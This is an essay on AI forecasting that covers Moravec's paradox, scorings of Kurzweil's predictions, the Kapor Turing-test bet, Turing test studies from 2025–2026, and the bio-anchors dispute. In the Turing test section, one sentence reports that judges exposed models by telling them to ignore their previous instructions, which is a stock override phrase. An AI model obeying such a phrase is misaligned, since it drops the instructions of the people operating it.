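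Companies are trying to close the gap. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data, collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data, or about 11 years' worth, in less than a year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take nearly 9,000 years, but if the amount collected doubled every year, it would take about 13. Goldberg hopes that robots doing useful work will supply the data. Ambi's machines had recorded 22 years' worth in four years while sorting over 100 million parcels, but data from sorting parcels does little to help a robot learn to do laundry.

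The availability of data explains several things that evolutionary age doesn't. People had already written an enormous amount of text and posted millions of photographs online. Simulations provide practice for walking, but not yet for handling objects. The explanation is incomplete, though, because a child learns to pick things up within a few years. The 100,000-year figure applies to current training methods, and better ones might need much less data.

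The child may also have a head start from evolution. Moravec described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as containing "a billion years of experience" about the world, in effect saying that evolution had already done most of the training. Under both explanations, robots lack this experience, but the explanations differ over language, which machines can learn from what people have written.

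### Checking success

Narayanan suggests that the limit on reasoning may be a lack of verifiers, which are automatic ways to tell whether an answer is good. A program can play millions of chess games and get the result of each one immediately, but it can't get equally fast and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments.

This fits much of what has happened since 2025. Developers can test whether a program runs correctly, and computers can check a formal proof, so models can learn to write both by trial and error. It also explains why chess came so much earlier than mathematics. The rules of chess define every legal move and the result of every game, whereas a mathematician has to decide which of endless possible steps are worth trying, even though the finished proof is easy to check.

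An ability seems to have arrived early if developers had either plenty of examples or an easy way to score practice attempts. There is no automatic test for good conversation, but models learned it by imitating text, and developers used human ratings to refine the result. Developers have neither advantage with housework, where a robot has to try each movement in real time and someone has to put the dishes back before the next attempt.

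In January 2026, Narayanan drew a stronger conclusion from this, that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. Results since then have made his claim outdated for mathematics, but they don't settle the question for law, where his point about feedback still applies.

### Which problems researchers choose

Narayanan mainly objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would sample from all possible tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers instead talk about tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, such as playing football, and tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI, such as searching the web. They ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging the brightness of an image, and say little about tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting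 share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Leaving out these two groups makes it look as if whatever is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa.

*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, an earlier essay, likewise attributes the paradox to the examples that come most easily to mind. It also distinguishes two versions of the paradox. Moravec probably meant that perception and movement take much more computing than reasoning. In the popular version, whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa.

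The objection is convincing against the popular version, which has no good evidence behind it, but weaker against what Moravec said. The laboratories at MIT and Stanford worked on theorem proving and on picking up blocks at about the same time and with the same computers, and had much more trouble with the blocks. Selective memory doesn't explain that result, though a few laboratories are a small sample. Moravec also had a narrow kind of reasoning in mind. Narayanan notes that he praised STRIPS, a planning program from the 1970s that worked out how to stack blocks from a complete list of facts and rules. Such programs broke down on real problems, where reasoning requires common sense. If common sense is one of the hard abilities, then reasoning in general was never easy for machines, and the late arrival of mathematics and programming is much less surprising.

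Narayanan also warns that the paradox gives people false comfort by leading them to expect robots to improve slowly. Computer vision seemed just as hard to improve until 2012. If data is the main obstacle, a better simulator or a large fleet of working robots could bring rapid progress, however long the human hand took to evolve.

### Learning from the surface down

Moravec's claim about how AI would have to be built has held up much worse than his claim about which abilities would be difficult. In *ripples and puddles* he compared conscious reasoning to ripples on a deep pool of unconscious perception. He doubted that anyone could build a mind by starting with the reasoning, and expected reasoning programs to continue to lack "comprehensive verbal common sense". Language models have learned much of that common sense from text, without first passing through a lizard, mouse or monkey stage.

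He could reply that language models aren't reasoning programs of the kind he had in mind, and that they learned from people who had bodies. A text about spilling coffee describes what its author saw and felt, so a model trained on it benefits indirectly from human perception. This reply would support his view of how intelligence first arises, but not his forecast, because engineers could skip the animal stages by using what people had already written.

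Models that learn this way do have gaps that would be very unusual in a child. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) discusses tests in which GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which children typically manage at six or seven, but failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can do at about three.

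Poor perception can also look like poor reasoning. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) examines puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pictures and applying it to a new one. Researchers had treated these as tests of abstract thought. When the experimenters separated perception from reasoning, they found that most of the models' mistakes came from misreading the pictures, and that fixing this brought large gains. These results are good evidence that perception lagged behind reasoning in the models tested, as Moravec's claim about difficulty would suggest. They also show that the models had learned to reason without first mastering perception, the reverse of his order of construction.

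Whether the gaps matter depends on what counts as intelligence. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a machine can be intelligent without any intuition about the physical world. It adds that a machine could in theory acquire this intuition without a body, though a body would make it much easier. Robots may therefore be unnecessary if human-level AI only has to do mental work. Moravec also wanted machines to do people's physical work, and for that goal it still matters that they have not yet fully matched people's hand-eye coordination.

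Language models may also help robots to gain physical skills. *Skeptic* (2026) tests a model with 27 billion connections on seven robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, turning on a stove and putting a plate on top of it. The model scored zero on all seven when it used skills that its own system had developed. When it used a library of skills from Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, it averaged 97.7 out of 100. The smaller model could carry out a good strategy but hadn't found one, and its system had abandoned some tasks after wrongly concluding that a step was impossible. Seven set tasks are far from a working household robot, but in this case reasoning came first and improved the robot's movement, whereas Moravec had planned to add reasoning last.

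## The dated predictions against the record

Kurzweil made far more dated predictions than Moravec or Bostrom. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and volunteers have checked the descriptions of 2009 and 2019 statement by statement. The main dates for human-level AI haven't arrived yet. Tests and forecasts from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of which ones could still be right, but that depends heavily on what each author thought a machine would have to do to count as human-level.

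### The 2009 predictions

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised both scorings. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) describe the first in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They broke Kurzweil's account of 2009 into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. Each volunteer worked down the list as far as they liked, rating each statement on a five-point scale from true to false. The researchers stressed to the volunteers that a prediction should have been useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, not merely impressive in hindsight. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

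In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers took part, and 24 of them rated every statement. The table breaks down the ratings.

| Judgement | 2009 (531 judgements) | 2019 (3,078 judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | about 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | about 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | about 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | about 15% |
| False | 32% | just over 50% |

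For 2009, 43 per cent of the judgements were favourable and 46 per cent unfavourable. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, supplying nearly a third of the judgements, but giving each volunteer equal weight changes the shares by only about a percentage point. In a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, 30 per cent of the judgements were favourable and 57 per cent unfavourable, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post on the results. Armstrong and his co-authors trusted this group less because its members didn't receive the statements in random order.

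The 43 per cent score is hard to judge. Armstrong and his co-authors called it impressive because many of the statements were specific. Kurzweil had written, for example, that people would harvest idle computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. A random guess that detailed would almost never come true, so 50 per cent is the wrong standard for judging the score.

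But some of the statements were easy. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Splitting the sentence turned a failed prediction into one failure and one success. As a better test, a commenter on Armstrong's post suggested asking non-experts in advance which of a forecaster's predictions they believe, then seeing how much better the forecaster does. Without such a comparison, the score measures how often Kurzweil was right but not how much he knew that other people didn't.

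### Kurzweil's own score

Kurzweil gave himself a much higher mark. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie, reports his count for 2009:

- 89 of 108 predictions were "entirely correct".
- 13 were "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years.
- 3 were partially correct, 2 were about ten years off and 1 was wrong.

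Kurzweil's first two groups contain 102 of the 108 predictions, or 94 per cent. In another count he claimed 127 out of 147. His leniency about dates explains little of the difference between his result and Armstrong's, because the 89 predictions he rated "entirely correct" are 82 per cent of the total on their own, and Armstrong's volunteers also allowed two extra years.

Some of the difference arises because Kurzweil divided the text into 108 predictions and Armstrong divided it into 172 statements. If four statements depend on the same invention and it fails to appear, a scorer who counts them separately records four errors, while one who treats them as a single prediction records one.

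More of it seems to come from how Kurzweil read his own words. He defended his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses on the grounds that a few such products existed and he had never said they would be common. To defend his prediction that people would commonly use translation software to talk by telephone across languages, he pointed to smartphone apps released at the end of 2009. Rennie criticised the same habit, citing a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said computers would disappear by 2010. If Kurzweil only meant that small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, this was already true when he said it, since many in his audience probably had a smartphone or an electronic organiser.

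The two sides also disagreed about facts. Kurzweil said that many if not most chips were already three-dimensional in 2009. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to have about 25 per cent of the memory market, and 6 per cent of the rest, by 2015. The survey supports Rennie on this item, although volunteers could have made the opposite mistake on others by overlooking new products they had never come across.

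Armstrong and colleagues concluded that readers should trust Kurzweil's model, in which computing improves exponentially, more than his personal judgement, because his self-assessment suggests that he doesn't learn much from his mistakes. That seems fair for his predictions for 2009, but less convincing for those for 2019, which did much worse after the model had another ten years to run.

### The 2019 predictions

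Favourable judgements fell from 43 per cent for 2009 to about 24 per cent for 2019. Armstrong asked for verdicts as of 2019, with no extra years allowed. This stricter rule may explain some of the fall, but the drop is still large, and most of the new failures weren't close to correct.

Five statements received only "false" ratings from the volunteers. All five are about virtual reality, including telephone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and artificial touch so convincing that many people prefer it to meeting in person. The volunteers gave their most favorable ratings to the predictions that an underclass would still exist and that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. Armstrong thought the second was a real achievement for 1999.

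Kurzweil's predictions about computing and AI had mixed results. He expected circuits made of three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be common by 2019, which was completely wrong. He also expected electronic memory to have fully replaced spinning disks. Armstrong considered this false, but the volunteers disagreed about it more than about almost any other prediction, perhaps because of the word "fully". Kurzweil did better on software. A commenter who reviewed the list in 2020 noted that speech recognition, live captions and everyday machine translation had arrived, though mostly in the preceding few years. The commenter also noted that parallel neural networks were in wide use, which few people would have predicted from the methods of 1999.

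Kurzweil was often right about what computers would do, but often wrong about what they would be made of or how people would wear them. Accuracy about what computers would do matters more for a forecast of human-level AI.

Some readers suspected that Kurzweil's predictions were right except for the dates. Armstrong suggested scoring the list again in 2029, in case everything was running ten years late, and in 2039, in case change was taking twice as long as Kurzweil thought. But a higher score in either year would be only weak evidence for this, because most of the predictions describe inventions that stay in use once they arrive. The score should therefore rise with time even if the original dates were guesses. An invention can also spread for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and teaching would be remote by 2019. This was not yet true in 2019, but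 the COVID-19 pandemic made it true for a while in 2020.

### From 1990 to the Kapor bet

Kurzweil's best-known date is for the Turing test. In his 1990 chapter, he expected disputed passes long before undisputed ones, and wrote an imaginary news story to show what a disputed pass would look like. In the story, a university announces that its program has passed. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, complains that the judge was unfamiliar with the field and had too little time, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus dismisses the result as hype. Kurzweil thought such reports would start in the first decade of the 21st century. He expected the controversy to last at least several decades and to end only with the top level of his scale, which he placed between 2020 and 2070.

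A similar story appeared in 2014, when the organisers of a London event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. The organisers relied on Turing's remark that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that Turing meant this as a prediction, not as the pass mark. Kurzweil was also unimpressed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

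Kurzweil's later books give 2029, but their predictions differ. In the 1999 book's scenario for that year, computers routinely pass apparently valid forms of the Turing test, but people still argue about whether machines equal human intelligence in all its variety. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes the 2005 book's stronger claim that passing the test by the end of the 2020s would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". A machine could therefore fulfil the 1999 prediction without being human-level AI as the 2005 book describes it.

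In 2002 Kurzweil bet $20,000 on the date against Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of 2029, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out rules that are far more demanding than those of any public contest:

- **People.** A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people who represent their views, hold two of the committee's seats and together choose the third member.
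- **Interviews.** Each judge exchanges text messages with all four candidates for two hours each. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews. Candidates may invent a life story.
- **First condition.** At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human.
- **Second condition.** The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

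The computer has to meet both conditions, and the second is stricter than it looks. A perfect imitator, which the judges couldn't tell from the people, would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places, and it needs to be in the top half. Ties count in its favour, but it would still fail between a third and a half of all trials. The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If the committee insisted on all three, a perfect imitator would probably lose.

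### Turing tests since 2025

Language models began to pass short versions of the test in 2025. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each judge chat with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decide which was the person. The 284 participants, who were psychology students and people recruited online, took turns as judge and human contestant. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

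The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of its games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent. Judges who couldn't tell a model from a person would pick it 50 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges weren't just guessing. They picked ELIZA in 23 per cent of its games, so they could usually recognise a weak program.

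The two modern models did this well only when they were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they were told only to seem human, they won 36 and 38 per cent of the time. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) compare this role with the Ukrainian boy, since both may lead judges to expect less. Jones and Bergen reply that a model can't win on tricks alone when it has to seem more human than the person on the other half of the screen. They concede that the people might have done better if they had played the same character.

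The other obvious objection is that five minutes is too short, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games that lasted exactly 15 minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent and Llama again won 56. Tripling the time therefore didn't let the judges reliably identify the machine. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but because the model and the game length both changed, we can't tell whether the extra time contributed.

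Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got the opposite result. Judges at a New Zealand university identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, typically after about 12 minutes. The researchers also staged Turing's original parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and judges were right in only 16 of 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers found that machines pass, but longer games in their own study didn't produce significantly more correct answers. The model is a likelier explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and was instructed to use formal language while making frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student's chat.

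The longest successful test so far took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models have seen relatively little Finnish, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They let the model write its own instructions instead of designing a character for it. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with 3 undecided. The judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took slang as proof of a human author. They did better when they asked about personal experience or probed for known AI weaknesses.

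With only 36 games, the experiment could have missed a moderate ability among the judges to spot the machine. The questioning was also less thorough than the length of the games suggests, because judges asked five questions on average while answering someone else's at the same time.

| Test | Time | Judges | Model | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | Up to 5 minutes | Students and online recruits | GPT-4.5 | Won 73% |
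| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | Online recruits | GPT-5 | Won 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, about 5 questions | Finnish volunteers | ChatGPT 5.2 | 16 judges wrong, 17 right |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit, typically 12 minutes | University members without AI expertise | GPT-4-Turbo | Won 1 of 37 |
| Kapor bet | 2 hours with each candidate | Three people chosen by the committee | Any | Must meet both conditions |

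None of these experiments meets the terms of the bet. The most important difference is probably the judges. Of the conversations Jones and Bergen analysed, 61 per cent included small talk and only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. The judges who did best said something bizarre or tried known ways of making a model misbehave, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges thought of this, but Kapor's side has a say in choosing the bet's judges and could look for people who would. Jones and Bergen leave expert judges and tests of an hour or more to future research.

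A judge with two hours could also look for abilities too good for a human. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who noticed that the human didn't know something any AI could have answered. A modern model has to hide much of its knowledge to pass, which Turing is unlikely to have intended. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". So a machine might fail Kapor's test in 2029 even if it does most mental work better than the judges.

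Forecasters on Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win his bet. Barnett (2020) asked them *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 their combined estimate was 85 per cent. On a related question, about a long test with informed judges who try to expose the machine, the median estimate was May 2029, only seven months before the bet's deadline. The forecasters' confidence in the bet is therefore somewhat surprising, unless they think its rules are easier than those of the long test.

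### Superintelligence by 2033

Bostrom set a much higher standard. His superintelligence has to outperform the most able people at almost everything, from research to social skills. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than a person at many others. A machine that surpassed people only in a narrow field, such as proving theorems, wouldn't qualify either.

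His forecast of the first third of the century roughly matches his separate estimates added together, though he didn't derive it from a single formula. In his slowest calculation, supercomputers reach his upper estimate of the brain's computing power in 2024. Allowing up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines gives 2034. He expected neuroscience to have supplied the principles for the software by 2012, so the date on this schedule depends on hardware.

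He argued that the last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, would take almost no time. AIs would help to build better AIs. Even without new software, he wrote, hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would soon make the same mind think several times faster, which he called "weak superintelligence". He also expected funding to rise steeply once people saw what human-level AI could do, but it rose before AI reached that level. His hardware argument is weaker now, because the amount of computing a fixed budget buys doubles about every two years rather than every 18 months, and speeding up one mind is harder than running more copies of it.

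In 2008, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent and added that he thought there was great uncertainty about whether and when it would happen. He asked readers only to take the possibility seriously. His claim is almost impossible to refute, because it is consistent with superintelligence either arriving or not arriving by 2033. It is also vague, since "less than 50 per cent" could mean 45 per cent or 5. It is fairer to ask whether the possibility deserved attention in 1998, and by 2026 it is hard to argue that it didn't.

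### How near human-level AI is in December 2026

The first measure is the length of the tasks that models can finish. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR gives each model a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and METR finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

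The formula that forecasters in the 1990s used for hardware can also be applied here. A working month of about 170 hours is between two and three doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is just over six. At the present pace, models would reach month-long tasks in about ten months and year-long tasks in late 2028. However, the tasks measured are mostly in software and have answers that a program can check, and a model that fails half the time isn't a replacement for a person. The extrapolation also assumes that a trend measured over less than two years will continue for another two.

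A second measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at the time. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

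That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, but the best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects. The two measures are fairly consistent. Models can now do long tasks when success is easy to check, but they are less dependable when the result has to satisfy a client. If human-level AI means matching people at nearly all mental work, it hasn't arrived, but the gap is shrinking quickly.

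Current forecasts mostly agree that the wait for human-level AI will be short. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its previous forecasts were much later, and estimates that moved this far in one update could move back again. Public forecasters on Metaculus were more cautious in October 2025, but still gave a 96 per cent chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040.

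### One date, several verdicts

None of the dates that forecasts from 1988 to 1999 gave for human-level AI has passed yet, but several of their intermediate dates have. The table also includes one of these intermediate predictions, Kurzweil's forecast of disputed Turing test passes.

| Prediction | What has to happen | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1990: 2000 to 2010 | A program arguably passes the Turing test | Passed, and came a few years late |
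| Kurzweil, 1990: 2020 to 2070 | No informed person doubts that computers can pass | Open, with researchers still in dispute |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2029 | Computers pass apparently valid forms of the test | Open, but arguably fulfilled early |
| Moravec, 1988: 2028 to 2038 | Machines match people in mind and body | Open, plausible for the mind |
| Bostrom, 1998: by 2033 | A machine far exceeds the best people in practically every field | Open, and likelier than it seemed in 2008 |
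| Moravec, 1998: 2038 to 2050 | Machines match people in mind and body | Open, probably too late for the mind |

If human-level means that ordinary people can't tell the machine from a person in a short conversation, it arrived in 2025. By that definition, Kurzweil's date of 2029 was four years too late, and the earliest date Moravec gave in 1998 was 13 years too late. If it means passing Kapor's test, nobody knows whether it has arrived. A model might be able to pass now, or models might still fail in 2029.

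If human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all mental work, Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks close. Present trends would fit an arrival between 2027 and the early 2030s, which would also be near the start of the range in *Mind Children*. Moravec's 1998 revision would then have made his forecast less accurate, because the forty years he allowed would have been several years too long.

Moravec wanted a machine that could also do people's physical work, and by that standard the later dates look better instead. Household robots are still far behind the timetable he gave for their first generation, so 2028 is almost certainly too soon and 2038 to 2050 is a reasonable guess. This standard doesn't apply to Kurzweil's 2029, because his test is conducted by text message and involves no physical work.

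## The dispute over forecasting AI from the brain

If AI that can do nearly all mental work arrives around 2030, several of the forecasts from 1988 to 1999 will have been right within a few years. Researchers disagree about whether that would vindicate forecasting from the brain's computing power, since a forecaster can reach a good date by bad reasoning. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that estimates of this power are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He was mainly criticizing a 2020 report that used a much more elaborate version of the method and got a median date of 2052, which now looks about twenty years too late.

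### Yudkowsky's argument

Although *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gets Moravec's predicted date wrong, its main argument doesn't depend on the date. Yudkowsky reasons as follows:

- The arrival of AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at any given level of knowledge.
- Forecasters can extend a graph of the available computing, but nobody has a graph of the other two.
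- The brain shows only how much computing evolution needed, using its own methods. Engineers will use different methods and may need far more or far less.
- As knowledge grows, the computing required falls. AI arrives when the falling requirement meets the rising supply, and a forecaster who can draw only the second line can't say where they cross.

Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computing speed to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing speeds seems more sensible only because people know less about how they use computation.

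The comparison with power consumption is a good reason not to treat the brain estimate as a threshold, but it understates how much computing matters. Giving AI researchers more computing repeatedly led to better programs, while giving a program more watts never made it more intelligent.

Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind with less computing than the brain uses. Neurons are so slow that the brain can take only about 100 steps in a row in the time it needs to recognise something, while a chip can take billions of steps a second. A fast machine can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. He also estimated that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. These arguments can't be used to predict when anyone will have the necessary skill.

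A character in the dialogue who represents Open Philanthropy objects that, in 1988, the same reasoning would have implied that Moravec's brain estimate was too high and that AI would therefore come sooner than he expected. Yudkowsky admits that the objection has some merit. As a teenager he had a T-shirt that said "Singularity 2005", and in 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself far beyond human level. He now thinks the right answer at the time was "I don't know".

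He also defends Moravec against the charge of overlooking something obvious, the computing needed for training. In 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it, with at most some adjustment in between. Even in 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results by putting all that computing into one. This makes the omission forgivable, but it also supports Yudkowsky's case, since the forecasters had little reason to calculate a quantity that turned out to matter a great deal.

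### The replies

Carl Shulman's reply, the highest-rated comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, treats AI progress as the product of computing, research effort and time. He thinks forecasters should focus most on computing because it has grown by far the most. He also argues that the method can narrow the range of dates without picking a year. Evolution produced human intelligence with a finite amount of computation, so estimates far above that amount are implausible. Human-level AI is also unlikely on a computer weaker than an insect's brain. And when spending on computing is rising quickly, the computing available to developers passes many of the possible requirements within a few years, so those years should get a larger share of the probability.

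Shulman thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem", although by 2021 AI was years behind Moravec's schedule. He added that Moravec had expected AI to take much more computing than one human lifetime of learning requires.

Vanessa Kosoy objected that research effort determines how fast algorithms improve, not how good they are. A constant number of researchers can keep making algorithms better, so slow growth in the research workforce doesn't show that algorithms contributed little. Shulman answered that other evidence can separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms, such as tests of old and new chess programs on old and new computers. But whether hardware or software contributed more in the chess results depends on the level of play, so they don't settle the argument.

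Gwern Branwen defended a weaker claim, that cheap computing allows the research to begin. He pointed out that the boom in neural networks didn't start as soon as computers became fast enough, and borrowed Moravec's image of seeds that take time to sprout. This fits the history well, but a forecaster still has to know how long the research will take once the hardware is available. Kosoy noted that supercomputers had passed Moravec's threshold by 2008, so if good algorithms follow soon after the hardware, AI should arrive much less than thirty years after 2021.

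Jacob Cannell agreed with Shulman about hardware and thought the dialogue had caricatured Moravec. Unlike Yudkowsky, he believed the brain is already close to the physical limits for practical computers that erase bits. Chips are approaching the same limits, so he expected hardware to match the brain soon, if it hadn't already. He thought most of the remaining uncertainty was about software. He argued that important new algorithms change how much a program gains from extra computing, so algorithms don't improve at a steady rate. If he is right, an estimate of the brain's computing power becomes much less useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive once computers have passed it.

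Paul Christiano asked what Yudkowsky was comparing the method with. He argued that calling it a trick that never works makes sense only if something else has worked better, and he thought past forecasts of this kind had done relatively well. In hindsight, he found Moravec's view more reasonable than the one Yudkowsky held ten years later.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably take a machine about as capable as a person. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes her method. She started, as Moravec had, with how much computing the brain does, but then made three additions:

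- **Training.** She estimated how many operations it would take to train a neural network as powerful as the brain with the methods of 2020.
- **Algorithms.** She reduced that number each year to allow for better methods.
- **Budgets.** She projected both the price of computing and how much developers would be willing to spend on it.

Training was the most uncertain part, so she used several reference points, which she called anchors, and weighted them by plausibility. One was the computation a brain does in a lifetime. Another was all the computation animals' nervous systems did during evolution, which comes to more than 10^40 operations. Most of the weight went to anchors that assumed a network about the size of a brain and differed in how long a task it had to learn, from seconds to years.

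According to a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, Cotra thought that about 10^35 operations would give an even chance of success with 2020 methods. Overall, she estimated a 10 per cent chance of such AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Yudkowsky thought that nobody would ever build AI the way Ajeya Cotra described, because developers would find a cheaper way first. He also objected to her assumption that better algorithms halve the computing required every two to three years. Applied to the past, that rate implies that the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much computing. They almost certainly couldn't have, because they stopped benefiting from extra computing long before reaching that level.

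Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the criticism targeted assumptions the report didn't make. He distinguished bounding a date from pinpointing it. On this reading, Cotra calculated when developers could afford one expensive way of building AI, and a cheaper way would only make the date earlier.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this in the dialogue. The calculation sets a latest date only if the compute-heavy method would work, and he suspected that larger versions of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level people might expect of a GPT-4. That now looks too pessimistic, though developers have since added so much reinforcement learning that nobody has really tested the plain design he meant. He conceded that he couldn't use the same argument to call Cotra's date both meaningless and too late. His belief that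 AI would come well before 2050 was a separate judgement.

### Why the elaborate model gave a later date

Cotra's forecast was more careful than Moravec's in almost every way, yet it now looks less accurate than the one in *Mind Children*, mainly because its target was so much larger. Moravec needed 18 to 20 doublings of computing power from 1998 to reach his brain estimate. Cotra's target of 10^35 operations was about 38 doublings above GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020. If the only improvement were in computing per dollar, doubling every 2 to 2.5 years, reaching 10^35 would take until about 2096 to 2115.

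In Cotra's forecast, growing budgets and better algorithms brought the date forward to 2052. Moravec had left out the computation needed for training, which made his hardware date too early as a guide to AI, and growth in budgets, which made it too late. Cotra fully corrected for training and was nearly right about budgets, but she allowed far too little for better algorithms. Correcting one error in a model can therefore make its forecast worse if another error, left uncorrected, had been offsetting it.

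Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces the mistake using figures from John Crox, who had compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data and companies' plans.

| Yearly growth | Cotra | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error came from algorithms. In a simple calculation that starts from GPT-3 and assumes constant growth, developers reach the equivalent of 10^35 operations in about 2041 with Cotra's rates, 2037 with only the computing corrected, 2033 with only the algorithms corrected, and 2031 with both. Her published median was later than 2041, presumably because she expected growth to slow. Crox made the same corrections to a 2023 version of the model by Tom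 Davidson, which also allowed for AI speeding up research, and its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest could match AlexNet with 44 times less computing, which meant the computing required had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for AI in general, because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test when they aim directly at it. Alexander thinks AI in general progressed faster than this test suggested. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later research found much faster progress on hard tasks.

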